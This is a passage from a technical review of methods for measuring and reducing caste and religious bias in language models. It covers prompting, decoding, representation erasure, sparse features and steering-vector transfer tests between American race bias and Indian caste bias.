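The Hindi rewordings stayed close to the originals, which partly explains the last figure, but they show that the Hindi scores are not just noise. A model can have a stable preference on a Hindi item that is largely unrelated to its preference on the English original. A correction learned in English might therefore reduce the average Hindi score but leave many Hindi-specific preferences intact. To detect this, researchers need to compare scores item by item as well as on average.

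Some of the differences may reflect stereotypes that models have learned in each language. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) asked four models to write debates in seven languages. The models attached religious stereotypes mainly to Arabs in English (94.8%) and mainly to Indians in Hindi (62.1%). A translated item about Arabs would miss this change. The category "Indians" is also too broad to show whether the models were describing Hindus, Muslims or Dalits.

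Safeguards may not transfer between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave 4,900 matching English and Swahili prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. If preference training in English reduces caste bias mainly by teaching a model when to refuse, the improvement could disappear in Hindi, even though the model shares much of its knowledge between the two languages.

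Kumar also wrote 21 items about caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration directly in the seven languages, but excluded them from the comparison because they had no English counterparts. The simplest way to start filling this gap would be to fine-tune a model on Panda and test it in English on the caste and religion pairs in INDIAN-BHED. This would show whether the fine-tuning reduces bias on Indian stereotypes without the added complication of changing languages. If caste bias did not fall in that test, a good result on American items translated into Hindi would be no reason to expect less caste prejudice in Hindi.

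## Building an intervention for caste or religion and checking its side effects

If a correction learned from American stereotypes doesn't reduce caste bias, researchers will have to build one from Indian material. They can instruct the model in a prompt, change how it picks words, erase information about social groups from its hidden states, or remove selected sparse features. The experiments below tested the first two methods on caste and religion, and the other two on race, gender and education.

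### Erasing identity or removing an association

An intervention can stop a model from using a person's caste at all, or it can weaken only the link between a caste and a trait. The first approach may be enough for ranking job applicants, because their caste has no legitimate role in the ranking. But people may also ask the same model which university places the state reserves for a Scheduled Caste student, or what the constitutional ban on untouchability covers. The model can't answer either question if it can no longer distinguish Dalits from Brahmins. Erasing religion would cause a similar problem, since Scheduled Caste status is open only to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists.

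Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, set a testable requirement that information about a group should not affect answers where the group is irrelevant, such as a credit decision, but should still affect answers where it matters. A test of side effects therefore needs both kinds of question.

| Option | What it changes | What a researcher needs for caste |
|---|---|---|
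| Prompt | The model's instructions | Wording that covers surnames and jobs as well as caste names |
| Word choice during generation | Which of the likely next words the model outputs | Access to word probabilities, a second model, and pairs of opposite contexts |
| Erasing the group direction | Hidden states | Open weights, and texts that differ only in caste cues the model recognises |
| Removing sparse features | A few hundred or thousand features | Open weights, a sparse autoencoder, and separate tests of recognition and stereotyping |

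### Telling a model to ignore caste

A prompt is the easiest intervention to try, and often the only one available to a company that uses someone else's model. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt on matchmaking. They took 200 anonymised profiles from the Indian marriage site Shaadi.com and gave each profile five castes and five incomes in turn. Five models then rated the profiles from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The prompt asked for the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste from a traditional family.

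OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated matches within a caste highest. For a Brahmin man, its estimated social acceptance score was 9.8 for a Brahmin woman, 7.1 for a Kshatriya woman and 6.5 for a Dalit woman. When the model rated matches from a man's point of view, each step away from his caste in the caste order lowered a woman's score by about 1 point, while having the lowest income lowered it by only about 0.3.

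Naik and colleagues then repeated the test on two of the models, adding an instruction to ignore caste labels, use only relevant information in the profile and refuse to adopt biased viewpoints. The table shows how much higher the models rated same-caste matches than other matches, averaged over the three criteria.

| Model | Point of view | Gap without the instruction | Gap with the instruction |
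|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Man | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4 | Woman | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| BharatGPT | Man | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| BharatGPT | Woman | 0.53 | 0.16 |

In Llama 4, the instruction removed about a third of the gap. What remained was mostly a graded preference for nearby castes. This becomes clearer if the gap is split into a bonus for sharing a caste and a penalty for each step of distance. Two different castes out of the five are on average two steps apart, so

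gap = same-caste bonus + 2 × penalty per step

Before the instruction, when Llama rated matches from a man's point of view, it added a bonus of 0.85 points for a woman of his own caste and subtracted 0.38 points for each step of caste distance. A woman two steps away therefore scored 1.61 points below a woman of his own caste. Naik and colleagues report that the instruction mainly reduced the bonus, while ratings still fell with distance. If the penalty stayed at 0.38, a Dalit woman would still score 1.1 points below a Kshatriya woman as a match for a Brahmin man. Someone who checked only whether the model still favoured same-caste matches would miss most of the remaining bias.

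The test is flawed because it kept the original prompt, so the models had to ignore caste while speaking for a person whose caste and traditional family the prompt described. A low score for social acceptance may also be a correct forecast, since many Indian families object to marriages between castes. A matchmaking site that ranked people by such forecasts would still reproduce the hierarchy. To find out whether the preference comes from the model rather than the prompt, researchers could leave out the evaluator's caste and ask for a rating of the profile alone.

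### Overcorrection

Prompts can also make a model overshoot the intended result. Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts just asked for a story, while others showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers then compared the castes and religions in the stories with official population figures.

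With the simple prompt, birth stories featured the General Category more often than its share of the population, by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 in Odisha. Asking for "another" story reduced this overrepresentation in all four states. The General Category then fell below its population share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed well above it in Uttar Pradesh. An average over the four states could have looked close to neutral because the same prompt overcorrected in two states and undercorrected in others.

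The mix of religions barely changed, and Hindus remained overrepresented in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh with every prompt. In Odisha their share fell, but most of the difference went to tribal religions rather than Islam. Odisha also had the highest share of invented caste names, at 18.2%, compared with 2.4% to 4.9% in the other states. The prompts never asked for stories that differed in caste or religion, so these results don't show what a more specific request would achieve.

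Matching the population share of each group can still give a false picture of how the groups live together. If a model picks the castes of a bride and groom independently, the share of marriages between groups will be

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the General Category, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes. With shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, this gives about 65%. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey that put the real rate of inter-caste marriage in India at about 5%. GPT-4 did write far too many marriages between groups, at rates close to what independent choice predicts. Readers may welcome such stories, but a model that describes these marriages as ordinary may also give poor advice to a couple whose families threaten them.

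### Changing word choice during generation

Developers can check each word before the model outputs it, instead of relying on an instruction. *AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) does this for caste and religion using two models. A small model proposes the most likely next words, and a second model, the verifier, compares them in two contexts.

The second context reverses an important word. If the original sentence describes a candidate in an election who feels "discriminated" against, the altered sentence might describe one who feels "privileged". The candidate's group is masked in both. For each proposed word, the verifier gives a probability P in the original context and P′ in the altered one. With m as the average of the two, the system computes

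D = ½[P ln(P/m) + P′ ln(P′/m)]

and outputs the word with the lowest D. Suppose "Dalit" has a probability of 0.30 in the first context and 0.05 in the second, while "teacher" has 0.04 in both. D is about 0.05 for "Dalit" and zero for "teacher", so the system writes "teacher".

D also shrinks as words become rarer. If a word has a probability of 0.02 in one context and 0.005 in the other, the difference is fourfold, but D is only about 0.002. The rule therefore tends to favour less likely words, even when their probability depends strongly on the context.

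Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained the verifier on 10,000 questions and answers about Articles 14 to 17 of the constitution, which cover equality, discrimination and untouchability. They tested the system on 46,000 masked passages from Indian news, covering 6 religions and 136 castes. They measured bias as the share of masked groups that a model predicts correctly.

This share fell by an average of 26 percentage points for religion and 15 for caste when the two models came from different families, and by 18 points for religion and 23 for caste when both were versions of GPT-2. Generation took about 6% longer per token. The training on the constitution seems to contribute less than the name suggests. Comparing contexts without this training lowered the rate for caste from 54% to 31%, and the full system lowered it to 15%. A version without altered contexts also reached 15%, so it is unclear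 which parts matter most.

The measure is a more serious problem. In one example, the passage describes a community protesting against the withdrawal of job quotas, and the model correctly fills in "Dalit". This counts as 100% biased, whereas "Muslim" would have counted as unbiased. But Indian law provides quotas for Scheduled Castes, and a model needs that information to explain reserved places. A model that wrongly filled in "Muslim" in a report about a Hindu thief would score zero for bias, although this is the kind of prejudice the system is supposed to prevent.

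Larger models such as GPT-4o also scored as more biased than smaller ones. Their scores may reflect stronger prejudice or just more knowledge of Indian news. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by splitting the passages according to whether the group is relevant, as in quota disputes, or irrelevant, as in thefts. A successful system would lower the rate only in passages where the group is irrelevant.

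The election example shows another side effect. The unmodified model wrote about a Dalit candidate facing discrimination. With AMBEDKAR, it wrote instead about a teacher who observes that identity can affect public life in various ways. The new sentence contains no stereotype, but it also no longer mentions discrimination.

### Erasing the group direction

Erasure changes the hidden states themselves. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a gentle form of it on hiring decisions. Their method has four steps:

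1. Run invented decision scenarios about Black and White people through the model. At each layer, average the hidden states over all tokens to get one mean for each group, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Rescale the result to length one, which gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
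4. While the model reads an application, move every hidden state to the midpoint: h → h − (h·u − b)u.

Step 2 divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation in each coordinate, which reduces the weight of coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. For example, a difference of (2, 1) with standard deviations of (4, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 2), so the second coordinate is now the larger. Step 4 is a version of the recentring that helped with race and gender in earlier experiments. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer and every token, with a second direction for gender.

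The researchers tested erasure on real CVs with names that suggested a race and gender. Instructions against discrimination worked well when the prompt was simple. But when the researchers added a company's description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Erasure reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only cue was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, although the researchers had used other text to find the direction they erased.

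All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, so a steering vector that pushed the models away from prejudice against Black people could have widened the racial gaps. Moving both groups to a midpoint avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on which group the bias favours. This matters for caste too, because a model might favour Dalit applicants in one prompt and Brahmin applicants in another.

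Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A test for caste bias likewise has to compare decisions on matched applications.

The side effects depended on the model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

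| Model | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Setting the component along u to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Even a stable MMLU score would be weak evidence that a model had kept its knowledge of caste, because few MMLU questions depend on that knowledge. A researcher would also have to ask the model about untouchability, reserved places and the history of particular castes.

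Caste is also a problem because it has more than two groups. Removing the direction that separates Brahmins from Dalits may leave Yadavs distinguishable from Rajputs. The means of k groups can differ along up to k − 1 directions, so the 24 castes in INDIC-BIAS could require removing 23. The texts would also need to indicate caste with cues that the model recognises, which rules out many surnames.

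These results seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that recognising race helped a model avoid bias, but both can be true. If erasure removes everything that distinguishes two applicants, the model has no basis for treating them differently. But if a negative association with leather-working survives, the model may keep the bias and lose the ability to recognise caste, which could have helped it avoid that bias. Developers could limit the side effects by using erasure for hiring but not for questions about law or history.

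### Whether ordinary embeddings separate caste stereotypes

Removing an association requires a different direction from removing an identity. The direction for an association has to separate stereotypes from their opposites, whichever caste they mention. In *IndiCASA*, Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in three encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector called an embedding. Their dataset has 2,575 sentences, including 498 about caste and 422 about religion. One caste stereotype puts a Dalit family in a cramped hut, and its opposite puts them in a mansion.

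The researchers measured separation as the average cosine similarity between sentences of the same type minus the average between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, ignoring the sign. Before further training, the separation was between 0.003 and 0.023 for caste, depending on the encoder, and at most 0.0014 for religion. They then trained the encoders to bring sentences of the same type together and push the two types apart. With the best training method for each encoder, the overall separation rose to between 0.33 and 0.45.

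Ordinary embeddings appear to contain information about caste stereotypes. A small classifier using the best encoder's embeddings from before the special training reached an F1 score of 0.859 for caste, and the training did not raise it. For religion, the training raised the score only from 0.710 to 0.733.

Similarity can be misleading here because it combines every property of a sentence. Suppose stereotypes lie at (10, 1) and their opposites at (10, −1), where the first coordinate represents everything the sentences share. Two sentences of the same type have a similarity of 1, and two of different types have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. The difference is only 0.02, yet the second coordinate distinguishes the two types perfectly. Erasing it would remove the distinction without first retraining the encoder.

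A high classifier score doesn't prove that the encoder represents caste prejudice. Many of the stereotypes describe lower castes as poor, and many of the opposites describe them as comfortable, so a classifier could score well by detecting huts and mansions without using caste. Adding sentences about wealthy and poor Brahmins in equal numbers would prevent this. Without them, a direction computed from these sentences might mostly represent wealth, and removing it would damage how the model represents poverty.

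### Removing selected sparse features

Shan and Mueller tried to remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B while preserving its ability to recognize race and gender from names. To test recognition, they gave the model lists of names and asked it to assign each one a race or gender. They then asked the same question about professions. No profession has a race, so a strong preference for one group indicates a stereotype. In a third task, they asked the model what education each profession requires.

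For race and gender, they compared the model's answers with an even split:

KL = P(1) ln[P(1)/R(1)] + P(2) ln[P(2)/R(2)] + …

P is the share of answers that name each group. R is the share each group would have in an even split, except for education, where R came from American employment statistics. With four races, evenly split answers give a score of 0, and a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives about 0.45.

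The researchers chose features in two ways. Attribution selects the features with the largest effect on the log probability of the model's answer. Correlation selects those most active when a particular group is present. They then zeroed up to 100 features per layer.

Removing the attribution features found with names and races cut racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2%, while accuracy at recognising race from names fell by 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and recognition improved slightly. The strongest features mostly responded to formal or technical language rather than to words for the groups, which may explain why removing them had little effect on recognition.

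Removing some other sets of features chosen by both methods increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%. Removing correlation features found with races and professions reduced name recognition by 14.5% and hardly changed the stereotypes. In the education task, removing attribution features raised the bias score by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every profession. Removing correlation features lowered the score by 30.7%.

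The successful race intervention lowered the bias score by 1.27 for engineers and 1.45 for sheriffs, but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. A caste intervention could likewise reduce bias about judges and doctors while increasing it for sanitation workers, where much of the harm from prejudice against Dalits occurs. Researchers should report results for each occupation as well as the average.

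The design would transfer well to caste. Surnames that the model can classify by caste would test whether it still recognizes caste, and modern jobs such as accountant or bus driver would test stereotyping. Traditional occupations would not work in the stereotyping test, because an even split between castes would be the wrong answer for them. The researcher would also need to check whether the model has started giving every job to the same caste, just as it gave nearly every profession the same degree. The autoencoder may also lack a separate feature for a caste that rarely appears in its training text.

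### After unrelated fine-tuning

An intervention may stop working when developers update the model. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for the connections within GPT-2 and Llama 2 that contribute most to biased answers about nationality and gender. When they fine-tuned the models on text unrelated to the bias, the bias stayed the same but the important connections changed. The important connections also varied with small differences in wording, such as adding "As expected" before a sentence about Afghans.

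Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, measured how fine-tuning changed which connections were most important for a bias in four models. They studied a more general bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". They listed the 300 most important connections in each model before and after fine-tuning it on the works of Shakespeare.

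About 90% of the connections stayed on the lists in GPT-2 Small, and about half did in Llama 3 8B. Only 2% of the connections behind positive statements about "us" remained in Llama 2 7B, and 10% of those behind negative statements about "them" remained in GPT-2 Large. Some of this change may be noise, because each of the three larger models has more than 500,000 possible connections and a small shift in scores can reorder the top 300. As with lists of bias neurons, a second search on the original model would show how much the lists vary even when the model hasn't changed.

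Directions may be more stable than individual connections. The direction that Karvonen and Marks found with invented scenarios still worked on real CVs, but they were using the same model, so this doesn't show whether a direction still works after the model is updated. Until someone has tested a caste direction after an update, developers should fine-tune the model first, then build the intervention, and test it again whenever the weights change.

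Both studies also found that the connections behind bias affect other abilities. Chandna and colleagues report that disrupting them affected how well the models recognised names of people and places and judged whether sentences were grammatical. Prama and colleagues replaced the activity of the top 1% of connections in Llama 3 with activity from altered prompts. This lowered the bias score by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for random connections, but it severely damaged the model's grammar, common sense and ability to predict ordinary text. Suppressing bias neurons and fine-tuning in English also reduced some models' knowledge or fluency.

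Shan and Mueller's better result doesn't contradict this. They changed selected features only at the tokens just before each answer, while Prama and colleagues disrupted about 5,400 connections in Llama 3. Name recognition is also a much narrower check than predicting ordinary text. A sparse-feature intervention for caste would need to be tested on both, and on questions about caste law, before anyone could say it had removed a prejudice and left the rest of the model intact.

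## Running a complete transfer test on caste

To measure how well a correction for American race prejudice also works on caste, a researcher can fit one vector on race prejudice and another on caste prejudice, then apply each in turn to the same caste questions. If the race vector works nearly as well as the caste vector, the two prejudices share much of their representation, or at least respond to the same intervention. No one appears to have run the whole test, but other studies have worked out most of the steps.

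### Finding a bias to reduce

The first step is to ask the model to sort the surnames by caste and check its accuracy for each category. In Dasanaike's test on names from Rajasthan, Qwen3.5-Plus identified 97.3% of the Scheduled Tribe names. But its accuracy across all four categories was only 27.3%, compared with 25% for guessing, apparently because it labeled almost every name Scheduled Tribe.

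If official labels are missing, agreement between models gives a rough idea of how well names indicate caste. In a comparison of three models, each pair chose the same category for an average of 46.6% of the names in Bihar and 30.7% in Rajasthan. The models' average accuracy was also higher in Bihar, at 58.2% compared with 35.0% in Rajasthan.

A model that recognises caste won't necessarily show caste bias in a task. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) added Indian names to CVs for 14 jobs and compared Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe surnames with other surnames. Four open-weight models showed no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting. After seeing the results, the researchers picked out individual comparisons with large gaps. DeepSeek gave a surgeon's CV 30 out of 100 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari, but Nemotron favoured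 Sneha Yadav over Sneha Jha by 78 to 55.

When Roy and colleagues asked the same models to invent names for people in various jobs, only 8% to 11% of the surnames were Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, compared with about 29% of the population. Because a model can underrepresent these groups in one task but treat them like other groups in a different task, a transfer test needs a task in which the bias appears.

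Ambiguous multiple-choice questions are a good candidate for this test. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts BBQ to India and adds new questions about caste and region. It covers eight languages, including English and Hindi, and each has 3,864 questions on caste, 4,800 on religion, 3,144 on region and 2,336 on socioeconomic status. Some caste questions name the caste, and others imply it with a surname, such as Agarwal or Goyal for Baniyas.

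The 3,864 caste questions come from only 25 templates, so many are near copies of one another. The researcher should divide the templates, not the individual questions, into one set for fitting the caste vector, one for choosing the settings, and one for the final test. Otherwise the vector could succeed on the test questions because it was fitted on the same stories with different surnames.

### Fitting two vectors of comparable strength

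The race vector can come from the original BBQ, which has the same question format. Both vectors are differences of means. Both question sets pair a negative question with its opposite, which roughly balances the group names.

Both vectors should be built from the same number of templates and pairs, because a larger set may produce a stronger vector, as Lu and Rimsky suspected of theirs.

The vectors also need to be the same length. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris. With unadjusted vectors, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same nominal strength amounted to between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length, depending on the model. Once the researchers equalised the strength and chose the settings using separate concepts, they found no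 significant trend.

For the caste test, this means rescaling each vector to a unit vector u and steering with

h → h − c‖h‖u

where ‖h‖ is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer and c is the chosen fraction.

The results also depend heavily on the layer and the value of c. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rose with strength, peaked, and then fell as the model's output got worse. At a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the network, 25% to 88% of concepts passed their tests, depending on the model. The range rose to 71% to 100% when they chose the settings on separate concepts.

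A researcher should therefore try the same range of layers and strengths for the race and caste vectors, using the caste questions set aside for this purpose. If the race vector still fails, a poor choice of layer cannot be the reason. The random vectors need the same search, because the best of 50 settings will often look good by luck.

### Placebos from names within one group

Adding a random vector of equal length shows how an arbitrary change to the model's activations affects the score. This is a weak control because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. A vector derived from real text unrelated to the prejudice is a stronger control.

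Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used such placebos in a study of mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with the same income, credit score, loan and location. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one associated with Black Americans and the other with White Americans. Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in 22 pairs, and 12 of those favoured the White name.

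The hidden states differed between the two applications in each pair. The researchers averaged these differences at the point where the model gives its decision to get a race vector. Its length grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

They then steered the model by adding the vector to approved applications with White names, to make them resemble those with Black names. At the highest strength in layers 18 to 24, this turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Steering denied applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, the vector instead had its largest effect on applications with Black names. A caste test should therefore steer in both directions and report the results separately, since an average could hide an effect that occurs in only one direction.

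Tripathy and Buckmann built the placebo vectors from pairs of same-race names, either both White or both Black. These flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the main vector's effect came from race and not just from changing a name.

However, the comparison favours the race vector. The within-race placebo vectors were much shorter, because differences between arbitrary names tend to cancel in an average, and the steering formula multiplied every vector by the same set of strengths. The placebos may have had less effect partly because they changed the hidden states less. The race vector was about 1% as long as a typical hidden state, so the strongest steering, which multiplied it by 40, added a vector about 40% as long as that state. Since Gemma denied nearly three-quarters of all applications, any strong disturbance might tend to produce denials.

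The caste version can avoid the first problem by rescaling the placebo vector to the same strength as the caste vector. To build the placebo, the researcher takes the surname questions used for the caste vector and replaces the two castes with two surnames from the same caste, such as Agarwal and Goyal, or Paswan and Dusadh. One surname, chosen arbitrarily, takes the place of the stereotyped group. The placebo questions keep the original wording and format but contain no caste contrast. Both surnames should come from the same region, or the placebo could pick up regional prejudice.

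### The transfer ratio

The figures in this example are invented. They show BBQ-style bias scores for one model on the English caste questions reserved for the final test.

| Intervention | Caste bias score | Reduction | Reduction beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | – | – |
| Random vector | 0.46 | 0.02 | – |
| Race vector | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Caste vector | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

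The *transfer ratio* is the share of the caste vector's effect that the race vector achieves, after subtracting the effect of the random vector from both:

transfer ratio = (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) ≈ 29%

A ratio near 0 would mean that the race vector did no better than a random push. Developers would then need a separate correction for caste, at least in that model. At 29%, the two prejudices may have something in common, but the race vector can't remove most of the bias that the caste vector can. American data could then supplement Indian data but not replace it. A ratio near 100% would justify using the race vector for caste on similar questions. It wouldn't prove that the model represents race and caste in the same way, since both vectors might work by making the model more cautious.

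The ratio also depends on how good the caste vector is. If a poorly fitted caste vector lowered the score only to 0.40, the same race vector would have a ratio of 133%. The choice of control matters as well. If a placebo made from surnames within one caste lowered the score to 0.43, using it in place of the random vector would give

(0.43 − 0.38) / (0.43 − 0.18) = 20%

For these reasons, a report of the test should include all the scores as well as the ratio.

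The ratio also needs an uncertainty interval. Suppose each of the two corrected reductions, 0.08 and 0.28, has a margin of error of 0.06. If the errors are independent, the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6% and 51%, so the same experiment would be compatible with almost no transfer from the race vector and with transfer of about half the effect.

In practice the errors are not independent, because every vector is tested on the same questions. To account for this, the researcher can draw as many templates as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recompute the ratio. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. With perhaps ten test templates the interval will be wide, and writing more templates would help more than adding surnames to the existing ones.

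### Hindi, religion and region

Testing the English race vector on Hindi caste questions changes the axis, society and language at once. Other combinations of vectors and questions can help separate them:

| Vector to test | Questions | What changes | Vector for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| American race, English | Caste, English | Axis and society | Caste, English |
| Caste, English | Caste, Hindi | Language | Caste, Hindi |
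| Indian religion, English | Caste, English | Axis | Caste, English |
| American religion, English | Indian religion, English | Society | Indian religion, English |
| American race, English | Region, English | Axis and society | Region, English |

Each row needs its own baseline, random vectors and placebo. Tomar and colleagues found more bias in Indian languages than in English, so an English baseline would be wrong for Hindi.

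The religion questions allow a further comparison. Of the 28 templates in BharatBBQ, 15 come from the American BBQ without substantial changes and 11 are new. BharatBBQ omits other American templates as irrelevant to India, including one about the stereotype that Jews are greedy. If a vector for American religious prejudice works on the 15 old templates but not on the 11 new ones, it has transferred only to stereotypes that the two countries share.

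### Reductions that are not transfer

A score can fall because the model answers UNKNOWN more often. In the invented example, the baseline of 0.48 could mean that the model gives an answer other than UNKNOWN to 80% of the questions and that 80% of those answers are biased. The race vector could lower the score to 0.38 by reducing the biased share to about 74% while the model still answers 80% of the questions, or by reducing the share of questions answered to about 63% while the biased share stays the same. Only the first is evidence of a weaker stereotype, so the researcher has to report both shares.

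*General damage* to the model is another possible cause. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probability of "approve" and "deny" fell below one half at the layers that responded to steering, so the model would often have written something else. The combined probability of the three options in a caste question can be checked in the same way. If the model is undamaged, its accuracy should also stay the same on questions whose text supplies the answer.

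For a decision such as a loan, the researcher can check whether legitimate factors keep their influence. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* does this with the Sobol index, the share of the variation in a model's decisions that one factor explains by itself:

S = variance of the average decision across values of the factor / total variance of the decisions

Steering Llama-3.1-8B with a gender vector raised the index for credit history from 0.33 to 0.34. Across four models, steering changed the indices of the most important factors by at most 0.01, while adding a first name to the application changed them by up to 0.07.

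Class prejudice can look like caste prejudice because many stereotypes of Dalits are also stereotypes of poor people. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which includes BharatBBQ in a wider set of Indian tests, gives the example of a model that attributes success to a "Pandit" and manual labour to a "Chamar". A vector that weakened prejudice against manual workers could lower the bias score on that question without reducing caste prejudice.

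To separate the two, the researcher can vary caste and wealth independently. Suppose a model picks a person as the likely thief at these invented rates:

| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Dalit | 60% | 35% |
| Brahmin | 40% | 15% |

Comparing a poor Dalit with a rich Brahmin gives a gap of 45 points, but only 20 of those points come from caste. An intervention that removed the effect of wealth would cut the gap by more than half and leave the caste prejudice intact. Comparing Dalits and Brahmins of equal wealth would show this, because the gap would still be 20 points.

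Naik and colleagues used this design in their matchmaking test. Income affected GPT-5-nano's scores most when the model judged, from a woman's point of view, how stable a marriage to a man would be. Men with the lowest income scored 1.1 points out of 10 below men with the highest. For a Brahmin woman, a Dalit man still scored 2.2 points below a Brahmin man with the same income, so class bias alone doesn't explain the model's caste bias.

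The race vector may still reduce caste bias through its overlap with class, since American stereotypes also link race with poverty. To check this, the researcher fits a class vector on the socioeconomic questions in BharatBBQ, removes that direction from the race vector, rescales the result and repeats the transfer test. If the transfer ratio falls from 29% to nearly 0, the overlap with class probably explains the transfer.

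Translated items can make a correction look more general than it is. Tomar and colleagues produced the Hindi version of BharatBBQ by translating English questions and verifying the results. To check for this problem, Hindi speakers can write a second set of questions from scratch. If the caste vector from English works only on the translations, it has transferred to Hindi wording but not to stereotypes found in Hindi.

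### Auditing a model that seems fair

Steering can also serve as an audit when a model's answers show no caste bias, as in the CV test by Roy and colleagues. A transfer ratio is impossible there, but an auditor can still ask whether the model's decisions would respond if its representation of caste changed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing* sets out a procedure for this. The auditor first defines the decision and states a requirement, for example that caste must not affect loan approvals. The next steps are to write test cases without explicit caste cues and extract a caste vector v from other text. The auditor then moves each hidden state to a neutral point h₀ and steers it in both directions:

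h₀ → h₀ + λv, with λ from −1 to 1

The model's *sensitivity* to the concept is the slope of its decisions against λ. The model passes if the slope is close enough to zero.

In a test of credit decisions, stating an applicant's gender changed Llama-3.1-8B's rate of "bad credit" predictions by only 0.7 percentage points, but the steering test gave a sensitivity of 5.1. Without steering, the gap rose to 4.3 points when the researchers used strongly male and female first names instead of stating the gender. Similarly, a model that treats "Dalit" and "Brahmin" alike could still respond to surnames or customs that the auditor didn't think to test.

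The size of the result depends on the vector. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, a race vector from one dataset gave a sensitivity of nearly 20 points for criminal convictions, but a vector from another dataset gave less than 5. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which may explain much of the gap. An auditor should therefore use at least two caste vectors from different sources and set the pass mark with placebo vectors. For example, if 95% of vectors made from surnames within one caste produce a sensitivity below 2 points, the names alone are unlikely to explain a caste vector's sensitivity of 5.
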